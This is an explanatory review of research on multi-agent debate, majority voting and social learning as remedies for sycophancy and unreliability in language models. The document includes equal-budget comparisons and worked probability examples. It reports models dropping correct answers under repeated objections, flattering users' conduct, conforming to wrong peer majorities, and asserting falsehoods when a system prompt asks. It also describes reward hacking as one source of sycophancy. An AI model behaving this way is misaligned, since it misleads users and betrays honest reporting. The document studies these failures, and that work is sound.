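# Whether multi-agent interaction and feedback improve reliability and reduce sycophancy in language models

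## What is being proposed, and how is success measured?

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies train them further to work as assistants, and these assistants sometimes abandon a correct answer because a user objects to it. Suppose a user asks whether 51 is prime, and the model replies that it is not, since 51 is 3 times 17. The user gives no counterargument and just writes, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then apologises and says that 51 is prime.

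Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of what is accurate or warranted. One proposed remedy is to have several models exchange answers and criticise one another, or to train a model on such exchanges. Proponents hope the resulting system would be right more often and less likely to give in to a user who is wrong.

In this literature, an agent is one running copy of a language model with its own instructions and message history, so five agents may well be five copies of the same model. User-directed sycophancy is sycophancy towards the person who asks. Putting agents in contact adds the risk of inter-agent sycophancy, in which one agent agrees excessively with another at the expense of its task. Conformity is the narrower case in which an agent switches to the majority answer because most of its peers give it. Reliability covers how often a system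 is right and whether it stays right when someone rewords the question, repeats it or pushes back.

### Sycophancy and how common it still is

One form of sycophancy is giving way to an objection, as with 51. Another is accepting a false claim that the user has built into the question. Researchers can check both against a known answer, but other forms have none. A model may validate a user's conduct, for instance by telling someone who let a friend down that the friend is overreacting, or it may overpraise a mediocre business plan. In these cases, "sycophantic" has to mean something like "more favourable than a fair outsider would be", and measuring it requires comparing the model's responses with human judgments.

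Repeated objections reduce a model's accuracy more than a single objection does. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) asked three small 2024 models (Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) multiple-choice questions and followed each answer with up to seven objections. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question drawn from 14 academic fields, Llama's accuracy was 32% after one "Are you sure?" objection, 9% after three and 4% after seven. Random guessing would give about 10%. Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 77% to 30% by the seventh objection when the simulated user commented on its answers. Llama improved little when given a standing instruction not to agree with statements merely because the user made them.

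Claude Haiku's decline seems less strange given how objections can add up. By their figures, when its first answer was correct, it changed that answer after about 10% of objections. Even at that low rate, if each objection eliminates a tenth of the remaining correct answers and none return, only 0.9⁷, or about 48%, remain after seven objections.

Current models hold to simple facts much better, as far as the public evidence goes. Mikah Sargent, a podcast presenter, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 the question about 51 and objected to its answer three times, finally demanding in frustration that it admit he was right. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 kept the correct answer throughout, and did so again when he insisted that Sydney was the capital of Australia. It yielded somewhat on a matter of judgment. Sargent described a quarrel in which Alex cancels on Jordan's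 birthday dinner an hour beforehand, telling the story once as Alex and once as Jordan. GPT-6 blamed Alex both times, but after two objections from "Alex" that added no facts about the dinner, it leaned toward blaming Alex "though only slightly".

Two facts and one quarrel are only anecdotal evidence, but the softening fits a larger study that a Stanford-led team published in *Science* in March 2026. According to TWiT.tv's summary, 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than people did in comparison answers. This is a relative figure, so if people approved of 40 actions in 100, such models would approve of about 60. Participants trusted the agreeable model more and rated it about as objective as the other model, which made it hard for them to notice the problem. The TWiT.tv article also describes work at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which models asserted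 that the Earth is flat after enough repeated pushback. The university adds that AI companies have made substantial changes since those tests.

Developers report on sycophancy in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, counts any "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition" as sycophancy. An investigator model played users and other parties in about 3,200 simulated sessions, and a judge scored each session on several dozen traits. (In this field, a judge is a model or person that rates others' answers or arguments, or decides between them.) Opus 5 misled users at similar or lower rates than three earlier Claude models, as measured by a group of traits that includes sycophancy. But the judge was also an Anthropic model, and the scores depend on which scenarios the company chose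 to run. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, and they don't measure how often these behaviors occur in ordinary conversations.

Efforts to reduce sycophancy can go too far. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists very long conversations and realistic multi-agent situations among the things its audit covers poorly. In the audit's multi-agent scenarios, the investigator plays the other agents. So flatly reversing an answer on an easy fact after one or two objections has probably become uncommon in the newest models, but sustained pressure, personal judgments and deference between agents remain much less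 well measured.

### The case for social learning

Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) state the social idea most broadly in *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents*, a survey for the IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence. They adopt a definition of social learning as learning influenced by observing another individual or that individual's products. They argue that humans owe their success less to bigger brains than to knowledge that earlier generations built up and passed on, which children pick up by interacting with others. By analogy, more capable machines would come partly from bigger models and partly from "building artificial brains socially", so that machines learn from other agents and teach them.

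Hillier and colleagues argue that a language model in training lacks the social setting that surrounds a child. As a result, they say, models need far more data. GPT-3 trained on over 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average 12-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million. They suggest this may be because models reproduce what people say without working out what people mean by it. This may be true, but the comparison cannot establish it, because a child also has a body, senses and a great deal of nonverbal experience.

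The phrase "trained in isolation" also needs some qualification. Hillier and colleagues follow the psychologist Michael Tomasello in dividing social learning into imitation, instruction by someone who knows more, and collaboration among learners, none of whom is the expert. A model that learns to predict human text is already imitating people, at least loosely, and a model that people correct or rate is receiving instruction. Ordinary training mostly leaves out two-way interaction, including collaboration, in which the learner acts on others, they respond, and it adjusts.

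Developers have since built teams of agents that do collaborate. Hillier and colleagues describe one that writes software through a series of discussions between agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. It completed about 88% of its development tasks. But the researchers caution that none of these teams learns in the proper sense, because the numerical weights set by training stay fixed and only the text in each agent's memory grows. The researchers expect collaboration to be more useful for generating experiences that developers can then use to train models by ordinary means.

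Google researchers tried a more modest version. In *Social learning*, a post on Google's research blog, Mohtashami and Hartmann (2024) suggest that as assistants built on language models become common, it could help if they learned from each other much as people do. In their framework, the teachers and the student are all language models. Each teacher holds private examples of a task, such as text messages that users have marked as spam or not spam. The teacher may not share these examples, so it writes similar new ones or a general instruction instead. The student adds what it receives to its prompt and then answers users' questions.

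*Social Learning* (Mohtashami, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the post, tested this with eight teachers and Google's PaLM 2-S model in every role. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the student solved 63.7% with 16 examples the teachers invented and 63.6% with 16 of the originals. On one version of the spam task, the student scored 88.0% with invented examples, 96.5% with originals and 14.2% with no examples.

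In the mathematics case, some of the teachers' worked solutions were wrong, but this did not hurt the student's performance. The researchers conjecture that the student relied on arithmetic it already knew and took mainly the format from the examples, including step-by-step reasoning. Learning the format is useful, but it falls short of one model correcting another's mistakes. The student also never responds to the teachers, and Mohtashami and Hartmann leave feedback loops for future work. They measured accuracy and the leakage of private data, not sycophancy, so the idea that social contact makes a model less deferential needs a separate argument.

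### Four ways in which interaction might help

The simplest possibility is that errors cancel. In a majority vote, a developer collects several independent answers and takes the most common one; when one model gives them all, the procedure goes by the name of self-consistency. Take questions with two possible answers and five agents, each right 70% of the time, whose mistakes have nothing to do with one another. At least three of the five are right with probability

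10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The vote raises accuracy by 14 points without any copy persuading another, but this gain depends on the copies making independent mistakes. If all five share a misconception, voting will not correct it. A vote can also increase deference to the user. If each copy independently endorses the user's mistaken opinion 60% of the time, the majority will endorse it about 68% of the time.

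Interaction might also expose errors, which a vote cannot do. Checking a claim is often easier than coming up with it. An agent that carelessly took 51 for a prime can quickly verify that 3 times 17 is 51 once another agent has written it down. This is the reasoning behind multi-agent debate, in which agents answer, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. The natural comparison is isolated self-correction, where a model revises its own answer without seeing any other agent's and may miss the same slip twice. Game-playing systems offer a precedent for learning from exposed weaknesses. Hillier and colleagues recount that AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against a mix of opponents that included agents built specifically to exploit its flaws. In a debate, however, an agent may also read a confident wrong answer and adopt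 it, so the procedure helps only if agents yield to good reasons more readily than to bad ones.

Another mechanism targets sycophancy directly by using a second agent that has no user to please. A developer can give this agent the question without the user's opinion. It can then tell the agent talking to the user that 51 is 3 times 17. For this to work, the second agent must not see the user's view, and the first agent must pass the correction on without softening it. The second agent may still defer to the first if its training has made it agreeable in general.

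Finally, a model might learn to use feedback. Hillier and colleagues give the example of a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. A teacher can mark the sum wrong, supply 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. The last is the most informative, and a pupil who absorbs it will do better on other sums too. In the case of sycophancy, using feedback well means changing an answer when someone gives a reason and keeping it when someone only expresses displeasure.

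A model may also learn to follow others instead of learning to do the task itself. Hillier and colleagues describe a navigation experiment by Bhoopchand and colleagues in which artificial agents trained alongside a human expert who knew the way. Agents that naively imitated the expert did well while the expert was present but failed once the expert had gone. The agents' learning lasted only after the researchers made changes that included removing the expert at times during training, giving the agents a memory and varying the terrain. The parallel with language models is loose, but for any group of agents that does well together, we can also ask whether each member would still do well alone.

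### Interacting while answering, and training on interaction

A vote or a debate happens while the system is answering. The developer arranges messages between finished models, which the process leaves unchanged, so any gain is lost unless the developer runs and pays for another vote or debate at the next question. A model can learn to use feedback in a lasting way only through training, which changes its weights. The user might then talk to a single model that has been through many exchanges in training and needs no other models when it answers. Evidence that interaction between models improves answers is weak evidence that training on feedback does, and vice versa.

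Hillier and colleagues report one fairly simple way to train a model on interaction. The model gives an answer, receives a comment from a person, and writes an improved answer. The developers then train the model on the improved answers. The comment could also come from another model or from a simulated society of models.

The standard way to train a model on feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it towards outputs that people prefer. RLHF usually has three steps. First, people write examples of good responses, and the model learns to reproduce them. Next, people compare pairs of the model's outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict which output people prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces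 the human judgments with another model's, which is cheaper and makes training an interaction between models.

Either way, the model learns to earn a score that is an imperfect measure of good work. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task better. If the people or models that give the reward tend to favor agreement, then agreeing is a form of reward hacking, which is part of how human approval can produce sycophancy. Social feedback is therefore a possible cause of sycophancy as well as a proposed cure, so it matters a good deal who gives the feedback and on what grounds.

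### The measures

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. For a discussion among agents it pays to look underneath that number, because an exchange can repair some answers while it spoils others. A harmful flip is a change from a correct to an incorrect answer, and a helpful flip is the reverse. Let A be accuracy before the exchange, h the share of correct answers that turn wrong, and g the share of wrong answers that turn right. Accuracy afterwards is

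A − hA + g(1 − A).

Suppose an agent starts with 70 right answers out of 100, loses 7 of them and corrects 9 of the 30 wrong ones, finishing at 72. Reporting only the two-point gain would hide the seven correct answers lost in the discussion. The formula also implies that discussion gets riskier as models improve, because it raises accuracy only if g(1 − A) is larger than hA. To gain accuracy, an agent that is right 90% of the time must correct its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils its right ones.

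Some changes are neither helpful nor harmful, because they replace one wrong answer with another. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku changed its answer far more often when it had started out wrong, up to about 50% of the time, than when it had started out right. This does not by itself show useful reconsideration, because on a question with ten options a wrong answer can easily become another wrong answer, and overall accuracy in their tests fell.

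An accuracy figure alone also doesn't show how much computation a method used. Five agents that debate for three rounds produce 15 answers, and most of those require reading the other agents' answers first. An equal-budget comparison gives each method the same amount of computation, so a fair test would compare that debate with a vote among at least 15 independent answers rather than with a single reply.

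The crudest measure of sycophancy is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a model's answer matches the position stated by a user or another agent. It means little on its own, because a model can agree without deferring. If users are right 60% of the time, a perfectly accurate model agrees with them 60% of the time. Even when a researcher makes the user wrong on every question, a model may agree because it would have given the same wrong answer anyway.

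Stance-change sycophancy deals with this by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached. Take 100 questions on which the user's answer is always wrong. Asked neutrally, the model disagrees with the user's answer on 80 of them. When the user states that answer, the model endorses it on 20 of those 80. Stance-change sycophancy is 20/80, or 25%. The full picture looks like this if the model sticks to the 20 mistakes that it shared with the user from the start:

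| Asked neutrally | Endorses the user's answer once stated | Still rejects it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the user's wrong answer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Disagrees with it | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The agreement rate here is 40%, but half of that comes from the model not knowing the answer. The 25% rate of changed answers may also be a little too high, because models sometimes vary their answers when asked the same question twice. A careful experimenter therefore repeats the neutral question too. If 4 of the 80 answers move to the user's option when the neutral question is repeated, the user's opinion caused only about 16 of the 20 changes.

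Accuracy and sycophancy can change independently because accuracy depends on what the model can work out, while sycophancy depends on what it does when someone disagrees. A better-informed successor might reject the wrong answer on 90 of the 100 questions when asked neutrally, then give in on 27 of those 90 under pressure. Its stance-change sycophancy would have risen from 25% to 30%, but it would still reject the wrong answer 63 times under pressure, compared with 60 for the old model. Someone who measured only accuracy would see an improvement both with and without pressure. A model that contradicted every user would score zero for stance-change sycophancy without knowing anything more, but it would also contradict users who are right. A test therefore needs to include questions on which the user is correct.

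A current model shows something close to this separation. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 has about the same net accuracy score on factual questions as its predecessor, Mythos 5, and a higher one than all other Claude models. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When its system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) asks it to assert something it knows to be false and judges to cause little harm, it complies more often than they do. This pressure comes from the deployer rather than a user, so the result is closely related to sycophancy toward users but not an example of it.

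## Does discussion give better answers than a vote among independent answers?

The claim that discussion makes language models more accurate goes back largely to an experiment at MIT and Google. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested debate among several copies of ChatGPT, and the group did better than a single copy. But a simple vote among the copies' answers, without debate, might have done as well.

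### How a debate runs

Each agent first answers alone. A language model's output is partly random, so copies of one model often give different answers to the same question. A program then adds the other agents' answers to each agent's prompt, with a request to treat them as additional advice and give an updated answer. All agents revise at the same time, and the program can repeat this step for any number of rounds. No agent has access to the correct answer, and no judge is involved.

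One of their examples concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the first round, one agent sets up the wrong equation and reaches 225 by trial and error, while the other gets 595. In the second round, the first agent corrects its count to 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 560, and the other agent keeps its answer. After one more exchange, both answer 595. A vote on the first-round answers would have tied, with one agent for each.

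Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds. Accuracy rose from 67% with a single agent to 82% with debate on arithmetic expressions, from 77% to 85% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, and from 64% to 71% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Du and colleagues saw some groups reach the right answer even though every agent started out wrong, and others settle confidently on a wrong answer. They described the agents as rather "agreeable" and found that prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

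"Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate" compared debate with a majority vote on reasoning tasks. The vote scored 69% on arithmetic and 81% on GSM8K, while debate scored about 82% and 85%. Each test had only 100 problems, so the four-point lead on GSM8K could easily be luck, though the 13-point lead on arithmetic is less likely to be. However, the vote counted three answers, while three agents who debate for two rounds write at least six. The paper left the vote out of the factual tasks on the grounds that the answers were hard to compare. This is fair for the biographies, but votes on the multiple-choice questions are easy to count. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the discussion and how much from having more answers.

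### What a vote achieves on its own

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 why a majority can be more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns voters who choose between two options, are each right with the same probability, and err independently. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as voters join. Five voters who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority 84% of the time, as calculated earlier, and nine give one 90% of the time. Below one half, the same arithmetic works against the group. Five voters who are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority with probability

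10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

A vote adds nothing when all the voters make the same mistakes, and copies of a language model can do so even when their answers vary by chance. Suppose a model takes a test of two-option questions and is right 95% of the time on half of them but only 45% of the time on the other half. Its average is 70%, the same as that of Condorcet's voters. A vote of five is right on almost all the easy questions but only 41% of the hard ones, which still comes to 70% overall, because voting helps only on questions the model tends to get right. The arithmetic test of Du and colleagues may show some of this effect. If each agent had independently had a 67% chance of being right on each problem, a majority of three would have been right about 75% of the time, but they measured 69%.

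With more than two options, the right answer needs only to be the most common one, so 35% of the votes can be enough. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a version of the theorem for this case. Let K be the number of options, N the number of agents, and Δ the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of its closest rival. When N is larger than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

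1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²),

which approaches 1 as N grows. The guarantee is weak for small groups. With four options and a gap of ten percentage points, it begins only above 400 agents, so they analyse small groups separately.

They also ran the missing comparison between debate and a vote among answers given before any discussion, using five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a single agent averaged 72.1%, the vote 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate was less accurate than the vote on average, even though it used more computation. It beat the vote on a few individual tests, such as professional medicine with Qwen, by about two points. Further rounds of debate mostly lowered accuracy.

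### Why merely counting answers leaves beliefs where they were

Choi and colleagues explain this result with a simple model of an agent. The agent holds a weight for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. For each peer's answer it reads, the agent adds one unit of weight to that answer.

Take an agent with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so that its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads the answers of four peers, each of whom is right with probability 0.6. On average, 2.4 of them give the right answer. The agent's expected new belief is

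(6 + 2.4)/(10 + 4) = 8.4/14 = 0.6.

The expected belief stays the same whatever the starting numbers are. An agent with total weight S and belief p in the right answer puts weight pS on that answer, and n peers with the same belief add np to it on average. The expected new belief is therefore (pS + np)/(S + n), which equals p. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The belief can still change in any one debate. With S = 10, p = 60% and four peers, it rises to 10/14, or 71%, if all four peers are right, and falls to 6/14, or 43%, if all four are wrong.

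The theorem concerns each agent's belief, but discussion can still make the final vote less accurate. Five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 60% of the time, because it no longer combines independent answers. This may partly explain why longer debates did worse.

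The proof requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of its peers. This is reasonable for identical copies before they start talking, but it fails when one agent knows more than the others. Choi and colleagues extend the result to such groups by tracking a collective measure of belief instead of each agent's own.

The counting rule is the more doubtful assumption. Under it, an agent that writes "51 is 3 times 17" has no more influence than one that just asserts that 51 is prime. Real agents read the reasoning, and they don't move by one unit per reply. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. Agents ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. In the models whose probabilities Qian could read, the probability of the chosen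 option stayed near its maximum even after a peer objected. Opinion questions have no right answer, so these results don't measure accuracy, but they fit poorly with the assumption that agents add up votes.

Departures from the rule do not always improve accuracy, either. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time and the vote 99% of the time, but debates in which every agent read all the others ended at 67% after three rounds. If the agents had drifted towards a consensus without favoring right or wrong answers, accuracy would have stayed near 81%. Choi and colleagues also biased debates towards the truth by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Developers could not use this method because it requires the answer key, but it gives an idea of how much debate could gain if agents were less likely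 to abandon correct answers.

### How a correct minority could win

Hu and colleagues (2025) model agents differently and reach the opposite conclusion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes both theories. In Hu's theory, every answer comes from a hidden "concept", roughly a way of understanding the problem. An agent that reads its peers' answers works out which concept best explains them. For each concept, it multiplies the concept's initial plausibility by how well it fits the question and by how well it fits each answer.

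Suppose a correct and a mistaken understanding of a problem start out equally plausible. Two of three agents give the same wrong answer, so it would win a vote. Each of them is twice as likely to give that answer under the mistaken understanding as under the correct one. The third agent writes out a solution that is ten times as likely under the correct understanding. An agent that reads all three responses should then favor the correct understanding by odds of 10/(2 × 2), or 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 71%.

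The theory assumes that at least one agent begins with a "correct seed", a response that fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept. Hu and colleagues prove that the agents' expected accuracy in the next round is higher with such a seed than without one. This compares a group that has a good answer with a group that lacks one, so it does not show that debate beats voting. A further theorem shows that it does under some additional conditions. The result depends on agents recognising that the correct solution fits better, but a wrong solution can also look compelling, in which case the factor of ten favours the wrong solution.

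Yoa and colleagues consider the two theories compatible. Discussion neither helps nor hurts when right and wrong answers carry equal weight, and it helps when right answers carry more. The dispute is then about how often right answers carry more weight among real agents.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare debate with a vote among independent answers. It defines recoverable headroom as the share of questions on which the vote is wrong although at least one agent had the right answer. Debate's gain over the vote is the headroom it recovers, plus the questions it gets right although no agent had the answer at first, minus the questions the vote had right and the debate gets wrong. Suppose the vote is right on 70 questions out of 100, at least one agent is right on another 15, and no agent is right on the last 15. A debate gains 3 points if it recovers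 6 of the 15 that some agent had right, finds the answer to 1 of the 15 that no agent had right, and gets 4 of the 70 wrong. If it got 8 of the 70 wrong instead, it would score 1 point lower than the vote.

They also tested whether agents respond to reasons or only to how many other agents support an answer. They took explanations from earlier debates, removed every statement of the answer, and gave an agent either a correct explanation or a wrong one of the same length. With two models and two sets of questions, correct explanations moved the agent further towards the right answer than wrong ones did. An agent that only counts votes would not show this difference. In another test, three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 33% to 66%. This is weaker evidence that agents respond to reasons, because an agent that believed whatever its peers told it would also improve.

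### Comparisons with an equal budget

Even when agents respond to good reasons, discussion might improve answers less than adding a few more independent answers would. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) tested this with 23 openly available models, most of them small. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. For comparison, the same model wrote nine answers independently, and a majority vote chose the final one. Each test had 100 questions.

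Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 5.7 on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and 6.6 on MMLU. It made no real difference on arithmetic, where a single agent was already right 91% of the time. Debate had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. The two were statistically indistinguishable on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and the vote won by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. Debate also took 1.6 times as long as the vote. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens because its agents reread one another's answers in every round.

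Ferreira and colleagues found that some debates had grown longer than a model could take in at once, and that the software had cut them off without warning. Debate scored 1.8 points below the vote on average before they corrected this, and matched it afterwards. A similar fault may explain poor results for long debates in older work.

Their agents did correct one another in a separate test of ten teams, each made up of different models. Changes from wrong to right answers outnumbered changes from right to wrong, and accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed flat through five rounds. Discussion therefore improved accuracy rather than being strictly neutral, but using the same budget for additional independent answers worked at least as well.

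The strongest evidence for debate at equal hardware time comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. It estimated the hardware time each method needed, counting both calculation and the movement of data in memory. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. The best vote reached 68.7% and the best debate 70.0%, with similar estimated hardware time. Mixture-of-agents reached 71.4%. In this method, several copies of the model each write a solution, further copies read all the solutions and write new ones, and a last copy merges the results. A single copy that revised its own answer did worse than one that answered once.

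Debate beat the vote by 13 questions in 1,000, a lead that chance could easily produce. Mixture-of-agents led by 27, which is harder to attribute to chance. Selection probably explains part of both leads, because each score is the method's best across a range of settings on the same questions. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to vary, while a vote has only the number of answers. As in the study by Ferreira and colleagues, extra discussion helped little, and the most accurate debates lasted two rounds.

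Zhao and colleagues compared a vote among 20 answers with a debate among four agents on eight tests, using a matched budget. Debate averaged 74.8% against the vote's 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% against 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Most of debate's lead with Qwen3-4B comes from one test of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Its average lead on the other seven tests is about 0.8 points. Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model, gained almost nothing from discussion.

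They also checked whether the gain came from how they picked the final answer. In groups of slightly altered copies of one model, they applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, to the answers from before and after discussion. Accuracy rose from 76.5% before discussion to 78.5% after three rounds. Discussion itself therefore improved accuracy somewhat in these groups, but this check doesn't show whether the agents would have done as well by using the same computation to write more independent answers.

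In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) at Amazon tested two models with about eight billion parameters each on GSM8K math problems and on MuSiQue questions, which require combining facts from several passages. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question. Debate was the best method only for one model on MuSiQue, where it used more tokens than the vote did, so the comparison was not strictly equal. On GSM8K, Llama scored more than 20 points lower with debate than with a vote of three. The token limit may explain part of that gap, because worked solutions are long and each debater had only 192 tokens for its first answer, while each voter had 320.

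### More roles, more votes or a larger model

Developers can also spend extra computation on a larger model or on agents with specialised roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 factual claims. For each claim, every method received the same prepared evidence, mixed with irrelevant passages, and could not search for more.

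A single model with nine billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly. When the same model read the evidence five times in different orders and the majority verdict was used, it got 196 right. In a structured alternative called a "Tribunal", two agents collected quotations for and against the claim. An auditor then assessed what each quotation established, without seeing which agent had offered it or what it was meant to prove, and a fixed rule turned the auditor's findings into a verdict. The Tribunal got 164 claims right and used about as many tokens as the vote.

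The Tribunal did worse mostly because it was too cautious. It reached no verdict on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had gotten right. When it reached a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the judge. Its rules also made it nearly impossible to return the verdict "conflicting evidence", which was correct for 45 claims. When the researchers let the Tribunal overrule the judge only where it had reached a verdict, the combination got 195 claims right, about the same as the vote. The Tribunal's agents never argue back and forth, so this result tells us more about dividing up the work than about debate.

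A judge with 27 billion parameters gave 156 correct verdicts, no better than the Tribunal, again because it too often found the evidence insufficient. Size matters far more when a model has to answer from its own knowledge. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, no vote, debate or other arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter Llama matched a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version.

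### Which tasks and models favor debate

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the main equal-budget comparisons.

| Study and model | Test | One answer | Vote | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| | MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU-Pro | 64.3 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
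| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | – | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | – | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B | GPQA | – | 35.6 | 39.3 |
| | MATH500 | – | 88.3 | 85.3 |
| Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, Llama 3.1 8B | MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| | GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, Ministral 3 8B | MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
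| | GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

On mathematics, voting matches or beats discussion in every row except the last. In that row, Ministral's randomly varied answers often contained broken arithmetic, so a single answer beat both methods. Voting probably does well elsewhere because wrong numbers tend to differ from one another. If three of five agents each make a different mistake, the two correct answers still win.

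Debate's small leads come mostly from difficult questions that need both knowledge and reasoning, such as those in GPQA and MMLU-Pro. On such questions, most agents can choose a tempting wrong option while a minority chooses the right one, and a vote will then always pick the wrong option. But the pattern is inconsistent, since on MuSiQue debate helped Llama and slightly hurt Ministral. Pavlíček and colleagues also describe a preprint on similar multi-step questions in which a single call with the same limit on reasoning tokens matched or beat five multi-agent designs, unless the researchers had heavily corrupted the supplied text.

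Whether debate beats a vote also seems to depend on how much the first answers disagree. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi grouped Llama's MuSiQue questions by how much three independent answers agreed. On the 74 questions with three different answers, debate was right 35% of the time and the vote 16%. Debate was right where the vote was wrong on 16 of these questions, and the reverse happened on 2. When all three answers agreed, debate corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Ministral showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

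The agents must also be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate? (2025)*, a controlled study of logical reasoning, agents that began in a correct majority almost always finished with the right answer, whichever model they ran on. When the majority was wrong, some models corrected it far more often than others, and the weaker ones were poor at judging their peers' reasoning. This is consistent with Qwen3-4B gaining from discussion while Qwen2.5-3B did not.

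None of these equal-budget comparisons used the strongest commercial models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the leading ones already solve nearly all the questions in the standard tests, leaving almost no errors for debate to correct.

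## Why do agents give up correct answers when they talk to each other?

Debate can outperform a vote only if the agents keep most of the correct answers they start with. They often give up some, even on questions they reliably get right when asked alone.

In one example from *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) ask Llama 3.1 8B what, according to Kant, is the only thing we can call good without qualification. Llama correctly chooses "a good will" from four options. The researchers then ask again, this time including messages from three other models that they had instructed to defend "right action", and a final line stating that all three agree. Llama changes its answer to "right action".

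In a live debate, one agent's switch from a right answer to a wrong one can lead another agent to switch too. Suppose two of three agents start with the right answer, so a majority vote would be correct. During the first exchange, one of the two adopts the third agent's mistake. The last correct agent now faces two peers who agree on the wrong answer. If it also gives in, all three end up agreeing on an answer that only one of them started with.

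### How often debate costs correct answers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among groups of three agents, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. The agents answered alone and then revised their answers twice. The researchers repeated each 100-question test five times. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a majority vote before and after the debate for five of the ten groups.

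| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
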